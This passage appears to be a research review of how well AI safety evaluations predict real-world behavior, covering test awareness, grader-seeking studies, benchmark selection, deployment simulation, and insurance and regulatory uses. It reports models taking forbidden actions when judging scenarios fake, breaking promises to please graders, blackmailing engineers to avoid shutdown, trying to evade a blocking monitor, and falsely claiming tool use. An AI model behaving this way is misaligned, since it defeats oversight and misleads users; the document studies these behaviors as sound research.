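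Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 apparently concluded that a scenario was fake and then took a forbidden action. The AI Security Institute is unsure whether Astra's simulated attacks have a similar explanation. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and if it attacks only when it is right about this, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model can also recognize a test but misjudge which behavior the test rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that knows it is in an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones.

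A related problem can arise when developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model might learn to do what its developer wants, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the right behavior, the two kinds of model act identically, so no ordinary test can distinguish them.

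*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

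The experiment used two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early and one from late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

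A tester who saw only the copy that expected a reward for honesty would have recorded a promise-breaking rate of 9%. A copy of the same model that expected a different behavior to be rewarded broke its promise almost ten times as often. An alignment test usually makes it fairly obvious which behavior the tester approves of, so a model's good behavior on the test may depend on that hint.

Two checks make the result more convincing. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method correctly identified that party on short coding tasks. They also repeated the main experiment with harmless coding style choices. On average, the o3 versions increasingly sided with the grader during training, while contrasts that did not involve the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

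But these were not the models OpenAI released, and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The invented documents may also have differed in ways nobody noticed. Safety training might remove the tendency, though Højmark and colleagues worry that it could instead teach a model which answers graders reward in particular situations.

Testers can make scenarios harder to recognize by building them from real work. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the original from pairs of real and simulated coding sessions, it wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Testers can also leave out the runs in which a model mentions a test. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol before OpenAI left out those runs and 57% fewer afterward, so they did not explain Astra's better result. Neither step deals with a model that recognizes a test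 without saying so, so Anthropic also examines what happens inside the model.

### Selecting and training for the score

A developer can raise a model's score without making the model much better by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Fund companies have long done something similar through incubation, in which they start several small funds privately, wait a few years, and open only some to the public. In *Mutual Fund Incubation* (2010), Richard Evans found that incubated funds outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. Once open to the public, they attracted more money than other new funds, but the outperformance disappeared. Investors saw real returns but could not see the funds the company had closed.

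*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a close parallel at Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The site let some developers test several versions privately and withdraw any they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in the lead-up to its release of Llama 4.

Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each one's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score should be about 20 points above that version's true level, so an equally good model from a developer that tested only one version would appear about 20 points worse. In practice, some versions are better than others. If real differences account for half of the variation in scores, about half of the winner's lead should last, by the same formula that describes how top-rated funds fall back toward the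 average. This makes the practice less misleading for models than for incubated funds, whose lead vanished completely. But readers can't correct for it unless they know how many versions the developer tried.

The choice of test questions can also distort a comparison. OpenAI built one set of attacks by telling other models to break earlier GPT models, and it says that lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore to be expected. For example, suppose two equally safe models each fail 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, with 500 failures in common. On a test made up of the older model's 1,000 failures, the older model would have a failure rate of 100% and the newer one 50%, so the newer one would look twice as safe without being any safer. OpenAI took half of the attacks from a model that it had not used in Astra's training, which guards against training for the test but doesn't remove the bias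 against the older models.

Training for the test is the more direct way to raise a score. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with the fictional dilemmas mentioned earlier, in which a model can protect itself or reach a goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that did the right thing. This cut its rate of misconduct in the original test only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this training lowered it to about 1%.

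The training did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits of other situations, so a low score on the test no longer indicated a generally well-behaved model. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer overall.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. These looked much less like the test, since the model had no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. This training used about a twenty-eighth as much material but improved the test score just as much, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The comparison suggests that what matters is whether the training teaches something general, which the test score alone could not show.

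Something similar happened with two models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and Claude Opus 4.5 had not, but both had blackmail rates at or near zero. In situations far from Sonnet's training, however, Sonnet misbehaved far more often than Opus. An insurer that charged the same premium for both because of their similar test results would have mispriced at least one of them.

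Kutasov and colleagues consider training for a test sensible when the fault is narrow, such as a single trick that gets past a model's safeguards, because the test then covers nearly the whole problem. A test can also remain useful after long use. Recht and colleagues found that years of competition on the same pictures had barely changed the ranking of image classifiers. But the competitors mostly used the test score to choose among designs, which reveals much less about the test than training on thousands of near copies does.

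Developers can keep a test informative by keeping it out of training. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept 432 private. OpenAI wrote some of its tests after Astra had finished training, including one in which a monitor blocks an action and the model must not try to get around it. Astra never tried, whereas Sol did in 5% of runs at its maximum reasoning setting. Astra's result is more informative than the same score on a test that had guided its training, but only about Astra. If OpenAI trains its next model on similar cases, buyers will need a different test to learn as much about that model.

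## Studies that check evaluations against later behavior

Measuring how far off evaluations usually are requires forecasting a model's behavior from tests and then counting what the model does after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this. The researchers work at OpenAI and had access to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026.

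### Replaying real conversations

The method starts with a random sample of real conversations between users and an earlier model. The researchers cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

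The researchers use the share of replies that the checker flags as their forecast. If it flags 25 hateful replies in 100,000 conversations, they predict 25 in every 100,000 after release. Once the new model is in use, they run the same checks on a sample of its real replies and compare the two rates.

The researchers also tested two alternative forecasts. One was based on the difficult prompts that OpenAI reports on in its system cards. These prompts are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. The other was the no-change forecast, which was that each kind of misbehavior would be as common in the new model as in the one before it.

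### Predicting the direction of change

For nine kinds of harmful content and three releases, the researchers could compare simulation with the difficult prompts on whether misbehavior would become more or less common:

| Change in the actual rate | Simulation correct | Difficult prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

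Simulation was clearly better at predicting large changes, while neither method did much better than chance on small ones. This is useful to developers, who care most about large changes. But they can't know before release which changes will be large, so for a new set of 27 predictions they should expect accuracy closer to the overall figures of 20 correct for simulation and 16 for the difficult prompts.

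Three of the six large changes that the difficult prompts did not predict involved extremist content. All four models had a failure rate of 0.0% on these prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The earlier rates are probably based on a handful of incidents, so their exact values are uncertain. Still, anyone who read the four 0.0% results as a forecast would have missed a large increase.

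Nine of the 13 large changes came from earlier releases that the researchers studied in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. The forecasts based on simulation were right about all four large changes, and those based on the difficult prompts were right about two of them.

### Predicting the rate

An insurer needs to know the rate of misbehavior as well as whether it will rise or fall. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior in each of three releases (60 pairs), the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the actual rates, so the result is less impressive than it looks. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

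Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehavior | No-change forecast | Simulation | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

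To compare the methods, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast a penalty:

penalty = −[r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the forecast rate and r is the actual rate. The penalty is lowest when the two are equal. It grows quickly when a common behavior was forecast to be rare, and it gives more weight to frequent misbehavior.

Simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Without the fabricated facts category, simulation would have had the lower average. It had the lower penalty in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Some of that difference is inevitable, because the no-change forecast can't be far wrong about a rate that hardly changes.

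A more elaborate predictor should improve on the simple no-change forecast, which assumes that a new model will misbehave at the same rates as the previous one. Simulation seems to add a warning when a particular kind of misbehavior is about to become much more or less common. For the many rates that stay about the same, the previous model's record was at least as good a guide. However, an outside insurer usually doesn't have that record, because developers rarely publish it.

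The errors were also mostly in one direction. For GPT-5.4, simulation underestimated the rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of harmful content, so an insurer that set prices from those forecasts would have charged too little for most kinds.

### The 21-fold error

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The no-change forecast was too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

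To find the cause, they also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in conversations that its own users had started. This splits the error into two parts:

actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / simulated rate with new conversations) × (simulated rate with new conversations / simulated rate with old conversations)

The first part measures how well the simulator imitates ChatGPT, since the model and the conversations are the same. The second measures the effect of changes in what users ask. Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. If it had imitated ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

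This is encouraging, because developers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict their users. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. But the conversations were only a few months old, and the new models offered users much the same features as the old ones. If a model could do a new kind of work, users would make requests that don't appear in any old conversation.

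Rates also changed while the same model was in use, and for the typical category these week-to-week changes were larger than the changes from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's standing instructions. An annual insurance policy would have to cover such swings even if the first month's forecast were perfect.

Calculator hacking also gives some evidence that simulation can reveal new problems. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations found it. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before release, even though the method later badly underestimated its frequency. The researchers know of no other new kind of misbehavior from the period, so this single case is weak evidence of how often such a search would succeed.

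### When the forecasts were made

Researchers who adjust a method after seeing the outcome can make almost any forecast look good. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues filed their GPT-5.4 forecasts in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulator more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set, so the researchers did not make those forecasts entirely before release.

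Only the April forecasts were significantly better than the difficult prompts by the usual standard, a p-value below 0.05. Their p-value was 0.006, compared with 0.13 for the March forecasts. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as favorable as the one observed if neither method were really better.

The researchers then found two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts. Correcting the difficult-prompt estimates strengthened that forecast and raised the p-value to 0.047. The other mistake was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Correcting it moved simulation's average penalty from slightly below the no-change forecast's to slightly above it, though neither difference was statistically significant.

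Williams and colleagues report all of this and warn against treating the corrected advantage over difficult prompts as confirmed. The forecasts made before GPT-5.4's release were not significantly better than either alternative. The improved simulator may well be better, but to confirm that, OpenAI would have to file forecasts for another model and keep the method unchanged until the results are in.

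### Whether the conversations look like tests

Simulated conversations were much harder to recognize as tests than ordinary tests were. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test or from real use, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

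The ordinary tests often had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabeled came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. In simulations that replayed conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. The search would miss cases where the model recognized a test without saying so in its reasoning, but replayed conversations give it far fewer clues that it is being tested.

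Tasks that use tools are harder to replay, because a new model may try to open a file that the old one never opened or send a message that it never sent. As in the coding test for GPT-6 Astra, another model simulated the tools, this time in about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's staff. At first, a model trying to pick out the real sessions chose the simulated ones 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services. This shows that the simulated sessions look real, but it doesn't yet show that they predict misbehavior as well as the replayed chats do.

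### Which uses the results cover

All the evidence comes from OpenAI's models, and the researchers work for OpenAI. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from companies that build their own products on the models. A bank's customer assistant would fall outside this sample, so the bank can't assume the forecasts would be as accurate for its customers.

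The researchers also measured misbehavior rather than the harm it caused, and they used an automated checker to identify it both before and after release. If the checker consistently overlooks a subtle kind of deception, the forecast and the measured rate will agree, but both will be too low. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone acted on a bad reply or lost money because of it, and insurers pay for such losses.

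Simulation is likely to miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI recommends ordinary tests for rare but severe risks. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and OpenAI still reported GPT-6 Astra's results on challenging requests taken from real use.

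Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. A regulator could therefore compare developers without access to their private records, though with much less confidence. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others, since all its conversations come from ChatGPT.

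### The "evaluation gap"

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. They conclude that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behavior, and give two studies as examples. Both studies support this conclusion, but neither compares a set of models' test scores with how those same models later behaved.

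In one study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained language models to sound warmer. According to Bengio and colleagues, these models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Models with similar scores can therefore differ greatly in reliability. But the researchers found this difference through further experiments, so the study is evidence that some benchmarks miss important faults, and a better test could have caught them before release.

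The other example is medical. Bengio and colleagues write that models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In the underlying study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, 6,234 US nurses and physicians evaluated over 307,000 calls with an AI agent that educates patients and follows up on their care. The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in an early version to 99.38% in the latest. The study's abstract reports no comparison between benchmark scores and later use, so it supports a weaker claim than the one Bengio and colleagues make.

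The study is itself a large evaluation by an interested party. Bhimani (2025), chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, explains that the company developed the method, and the calls were with its own product. Advice that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% between versions before falling to 0.00%, while advice that could cause minor harm fell with each new version. A buyer who looked only at the share of correct answers would have missed the temporary rise in the most serious errors.

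Even if all 307,000 calls had tested the latest version, the final result of zero severe harms would still be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 100,000. The calls were spread over four versions, so the actual upper bound must be higher.

*Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a later paper from Hippocratic AI, reports a clinical safety score of 99.9% over more than 10 million real patient calls. This score and the earlier 99.38% measure different things, so the new result does not confirm the old one. To check its forecast, the company would have to apply the same definition of an error to both sets of calls.

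### Recalls of AI medical devices

Regulators can compare the evidence gathered before a medical device is sold with a public record of device failures. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) describes how reports in an FDA database showed that some devices worked less well for patients of certain races. Health officials then issued guidance on including a fair range of people in trials. AI developers could improve their tests in the same way if they had a comparable record.

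*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's list of recalls. Nearly all had gone through a procedure that does not require companies to test the device on patients first. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared through that procedure. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

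After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, the researchers found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). On this evidence, whether a company tested its device on clinical data helps predict recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

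A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker relation. It followed 903 devices, and companies had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one, but much of this difference may reflect the kind of device. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware and only 2.1% of software-only devices, probably in part because hardware adds ways to fail.

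Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences and estimated that a typical device combining software and hardware had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% risk with one. The margins of error overlapped almost completely. Devices whose records didn't show whether there had been a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with one, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes the possibility of no difference. The researchers still counted this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

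Both studies compare devices with and without a clinical study. Neither tests whether a device that scored 95% in its study later did better than one that scored 90%, which a buyer comparing scores would want to know. A clinical study can also be too limited to reveal much. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied Ren and colleagues' data, found details of the study design for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with clinical studies.

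Recalls are an imperfect measure of failure too. Someone has to notice a fault and report it, and a company may fix software with an ordinary update that never appears as a recall. A widely used device from a careful company could therefore have more recalls than a worse one that few people examine.

### Insurance claims for driverless cars

Insurance claims can give a more direct count of harm. Driverless cars suit this method well because the company knows how many miles its cars have driven and its insurer knows how many claims it has received. Researchers can divide claims by miles and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same places.

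Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles and causes 10 claims, while human drivers would have caused 60 over the same distance. Chance could hardly explain the difference, since 10 observed claims are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number of up to about 17. An insurer could use this record to set a price without knowing how the cars had done in any test. It would still have to allow for claims filed late and for changes to the software or the roads the cars use. Even 20 million miles would give only a rough estimate of the death rate, because deaths are far rarer than claims.

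A good claims record shows that the cars have been safe, but not that the company's tests predicted their safety. To check the tests, researchers would need the company's forecast crash rate for each software version and the claims that version later caused. If the versions with lower forecast rates also had fewer claims per mile, the tests would have some predictive validity, and an insurer could use them to help price a new version that has no claims record yet. The same comparison would work for the bank's assistant, with conversations in place of miles, but the bank and its insurer would first have to agree on what counts as a claim and record every one.

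## What evidence each use of an evaluation requires

A score that is good evidence for one decision can be poor evidence for another. If an insurer found that a company's test results for its driverless cars closely matched the cars' later claims, it would have good reason to use those tests to set premiums. A regulator worried about a rare software fault that could stop every car at once would learn very little from the same match.

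### Validity belongs to a use

This idea comes from educational and psychological testing. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) summarizes the psychologist Samuel Messick's view that researchers should validate the inferences people draw from a score rather than the test itself. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure in which researchers write down every step from the score to the decision, then check the steps most likely to fail. For the bank's assistant, those steps are the inferences across the gaps in sample size, conditions, system and time.

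*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same view to AI. The further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the more evidence it needs. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might infer that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The Olympiad score supports the textbook claim fairly well, because the problems draw on similar techniques and anyone can check the answers. It supports the claim about reasoning much less well, because reasoning is an abstract quality that nobody can measure directly and covers far more than contest problems.

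A test that doesn't support a broad claim can still support a narrower one. The 520 clean answers are decent evidence that the model usually refuses blunt harmful requests, but poor evidence of how it would behave over a year of banking work.

Denny Borsboom and some other psychologists reject this account of validity. They hold that a test is valid if the quality it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores, regardless of how people use the scores. But a buyer who adopted this definition would still have to find out whether the scores predict harm, so the dispute is mostly about terminology.

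Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces the framework to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Outsiders can't answer the third question about ElevenLabs' voice agents because the company didn't publish how many tests the agents failed.

### A buyer choosing between two systems

Suppose the bank must choose between two assistants at the same price, and their harm rates differ by d. The better-scoring assistant is really the safer one with probability q. If the bank follows the test, it ends up with the worse assistant with probability 1 − q, whereas a coin toss would give it the worse one half the time. Following the test therefore lowers the expected harm rate by

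0.5d − (1 − q)d = (q − 0.5)d

OpenAI's forecasts of large changes in ChatGPT's misbehavior offer two values of q to try out: 7/13 for the difficult prompts and 12/13 for simulation. Suppose the harm rates differ by 1 in 1,000, the bank expects 100,000 uses, and each failure costs it $200:

| q | Failures avoided, compared with a coin toss | Saving | Most the bank should pay extra for the better-scoring system |
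|---|---|---|---|
| 7/13 | 3.8 | $770 | $1,540 |
| 12/13 | 42.3 | $8,460 | $16,920 |

The last column is twice the saving because a bank deciding whether to pay more compares the better-scoring system with the other one, not with a random choice between the two. These values of q are only illustrations. They describe large changes between successive models from one developer, and nobody has measured how often a safety test correctly ranks rival products.

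If the two systems cost the same, the bank needs only a test that ranks them correctly more often than not. If the better-scoring system costs more, the bank also needs a rough estimate of d, which a ranking alone can't provide.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that using the same measurement procedure for two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. An English-only test, for example, may rank them wrongly for Spanish-speaking customers.

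The bank can get better evidence by having both assistants answer the same sample of its customers' past questions, with its own instructions and tools in place. Questions that both handle well, or both badly, don't affect the ranking, so the bank can concentrate on those where only one fails. If there are ten of these and one assistant does better on nine, chance is an unlikely explanation, since two equally good assistants would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. If the split is six to four, the bank has learned little and might as well choose on price. This trial mostly reveals common failures, though, and the assistant that makes fewer of them may not be better at resisting a skilled attacker.

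### An insurer setting a price

The insurer needs the level of the harm rate:

expected loss = number of uses × harm rate × average cost of a failure

The developer's test gives it no failures in 520 trials. It can't use a rate of zero, because it would then charge nothing for the risk. One common fix is to smooth the result by adding half a failure and one trial, which gives 0.5/521. Another is the estimate of 1 in 522 that follows from considering every harm rate equally likely before the test. A very cautious insurer might use the 95% upper bound. For 100,000 uses at $200 per failure, the results are:

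| Harm rate used | Expected failures | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in 521 | 96 | $19,000 |
| 1 in 522 | 192 | $38,000 |
| 95% upper bound (0.57%) | 574 | $115,000 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest, even though the test result is the same in every row. With so little data, the insurer's choice of method largely determines the price.

Claims from systems the insurer has already covered would help it choose. Suppose the smoothed estimates predicted 960 failures across ten similar systems, and their owners reported 2,400. The insurer could multiply its next estimate by 2.5 and expect a loss of $48,000 instead of $19,000. A test can therefore be badly wrong about the number of failures and still be useful for pricing, as long as it is wrong by a similar factor each time.

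But suppose the estimates were correct for five of the systems and four times too low for the other five. The average correction would still be 2.5, so the insurer would charge every owner $48,000, whether their system cost it $19,000 or $77,000. The owners of the safer systems would look for a cheaper policy elsewhere, leaving the insurer with the systems it loses money on. So the insurer needs to know both the average error and how much the error varies between systems.

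The assumed $200 per failure could also be too low. If one failure in every 1,000 costs $1 million and the rest cost $200, the average is about $1,200, and the lowest estimate in the table rises from $19,000 to $115,000. This is the same increase as moving from the smoothed rate to the upper bound, and a test that only counts harmful answers can't detect it. Until the insurer has seen enough claims to know how large they get, it can limit its losses by capping what the policy pays.

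### A regulator setting a limit

A regulator that approves a model for sale is dealing with a developer that wants to pass the evaluation. The regulator also needs an upper bound on risk that still holds after the developer updates the model and attackers study it, so an approval should specify when it stops being valid.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's management, as well as reviews after a new release or serious incident and continuous automated monitoring of the model's behavior. Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations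 that evaluate or insure AI systems and might benefit from demand for audits, but that doesn't affect the argument for letting findings expire.

Here is how an approval based on the 520 clean trials might work:

- **Scope.** The approval names the model version, its instructions, its tools and the languages it may work in.
- **Expiry.** It ends after three months even if nobody reports a change, because users and attackers may have changed. An EU certificate for a stand-alone system can last four years.
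- **Retest triggers.** A new underlying model, a new tool or a serious incident suspends it until the developer repeats the test.
- **Monitoring.** Each week the deployer checks a random 1,000 answers. If the harm rate is at the upper bound of 0.57%, it should find about six harmful ones. It would find 13 or more in fewer than one week in a hundred, so that number also triggers a retest.

Monitoring can find problems that testing before release can't. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* gives a medical example. A US database of reports on vaccine side effects helped officials discover heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. They responded with a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

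The regulator also has to stop developers from retaking the test until they pass. A model that does harm once in 100 answers has only a 0.5% chance of answering 520 prompts without doing harm. But if a developer submits 100 slightly different versions that are equally unsafe, and their results are independent, there is about a 42% chance that at least one passes. The regulator should therefore record every attempt and account for them all when it calculates the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers. If it permits ten attempts, the bound after a test with no harmful answers rises from 0.57% to about 1.0%.

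Fresh, secret prompts for each attempt would make it harder to train for the test, but outsiders can't judge the quality of prompts they never see. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's.

### Forecasts that anyone can score

A developer could supply much of this evidence by publishing forecasts of misbehavior rates before each release and the observed rates afterward. A range is more informative than a single number. If a developer gives an 80% range for each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, about 16 of the observed rates should fall within their ranges. If only nine do, insurers will know to widen the ranges before using them. OpenAI has registered forecasts for only one release so far, GPT-5.4.

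Comparing forecasts with outcomes can also improve the tests. *Toward an Evaluation Science* describes a hypothetical AI system that writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. Monitoring would reveal this, and developers could then test whether code is easy to read as well as whether it runs.

Regulators can also check how well a developer understands its model before release. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research institute GovAI, calls this a prediction evaluation. The developer submits a model and its test results, and the regulator uses them to build new tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs. The regulator describes the new tests in detail but keeps the developer in a monitored setting where it can't run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares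 the predictions with what the model does.

A developer that predicts little better than chance probably doesn't understand how its results carry over to new situations. Chan suggests that the regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improve.

A developer can score well at predicting a model's results without understanding the model. If the model fails 90% of the new tasks, someone who predicts failure every time will be right 90% of the time. Chan proposes comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing its training used. Underestimating a dangerous ability is also usually worse than overestimating it. But if the regulator penalizes only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate, so Chan suggests also grading the reasons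 they give for their predictions.

Chan acknowledges that a developer could run more tests without predicting the results. If the tests all went well, the developer might be justified in trusting the model even if some results were surprising. Both sets are also still tests, so a model that recognizes them could behave predictably throughout but differently with real users. Poor predictions are therefore a stronger reason for concern than good predictions are for confidence.

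### What credit ratings show

For decades, credit rating agencies have graded borrowers by how likely they are to repay and published how many borrowers with each grade defaulted. Over five years, well under 1% of companies with the top grade have defaulted, compared with more than 10% of those graded B, several steps lower. A lender can use these figures to estimate the probability that a borrower with a given grade will default. AI evaluators are only starting to do similar work, and no buyer or insurer can yet derive such a probability from an AIUC-1 certificate.

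In the years before 2008, the agencies gave the same letter grades to a different product, collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), many of which pooled securities backed by risky home loans. There was little record of how such products behaved when house prices fell nationwide, and the agencies' models greatly underestimated how many loans would fail together. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's put the chance of a top-rated CDO defaulting within five years at 0.12%. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times as many as predicted.

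Credit rating agencies had a long record of rating companies, which gave investors who knew it good reason to trust a top rating for a company. That record was much weaker support for a top rating on a collateralized debt obligation, because it covered a different kind of borrower. AI evaluators could easily repeat the mistake of relying on a record for cases it doesn't cover. Even if years of data showed that a test predicted complaints about chatbots, a company would need new evidence before relying on that test for an agent that can move money.

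### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can't compare test results with later behavior if only the developer has the records. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded assessors, people from outside organizations who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal data and staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written under earlier terms, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, although Anthropic made no redactions.

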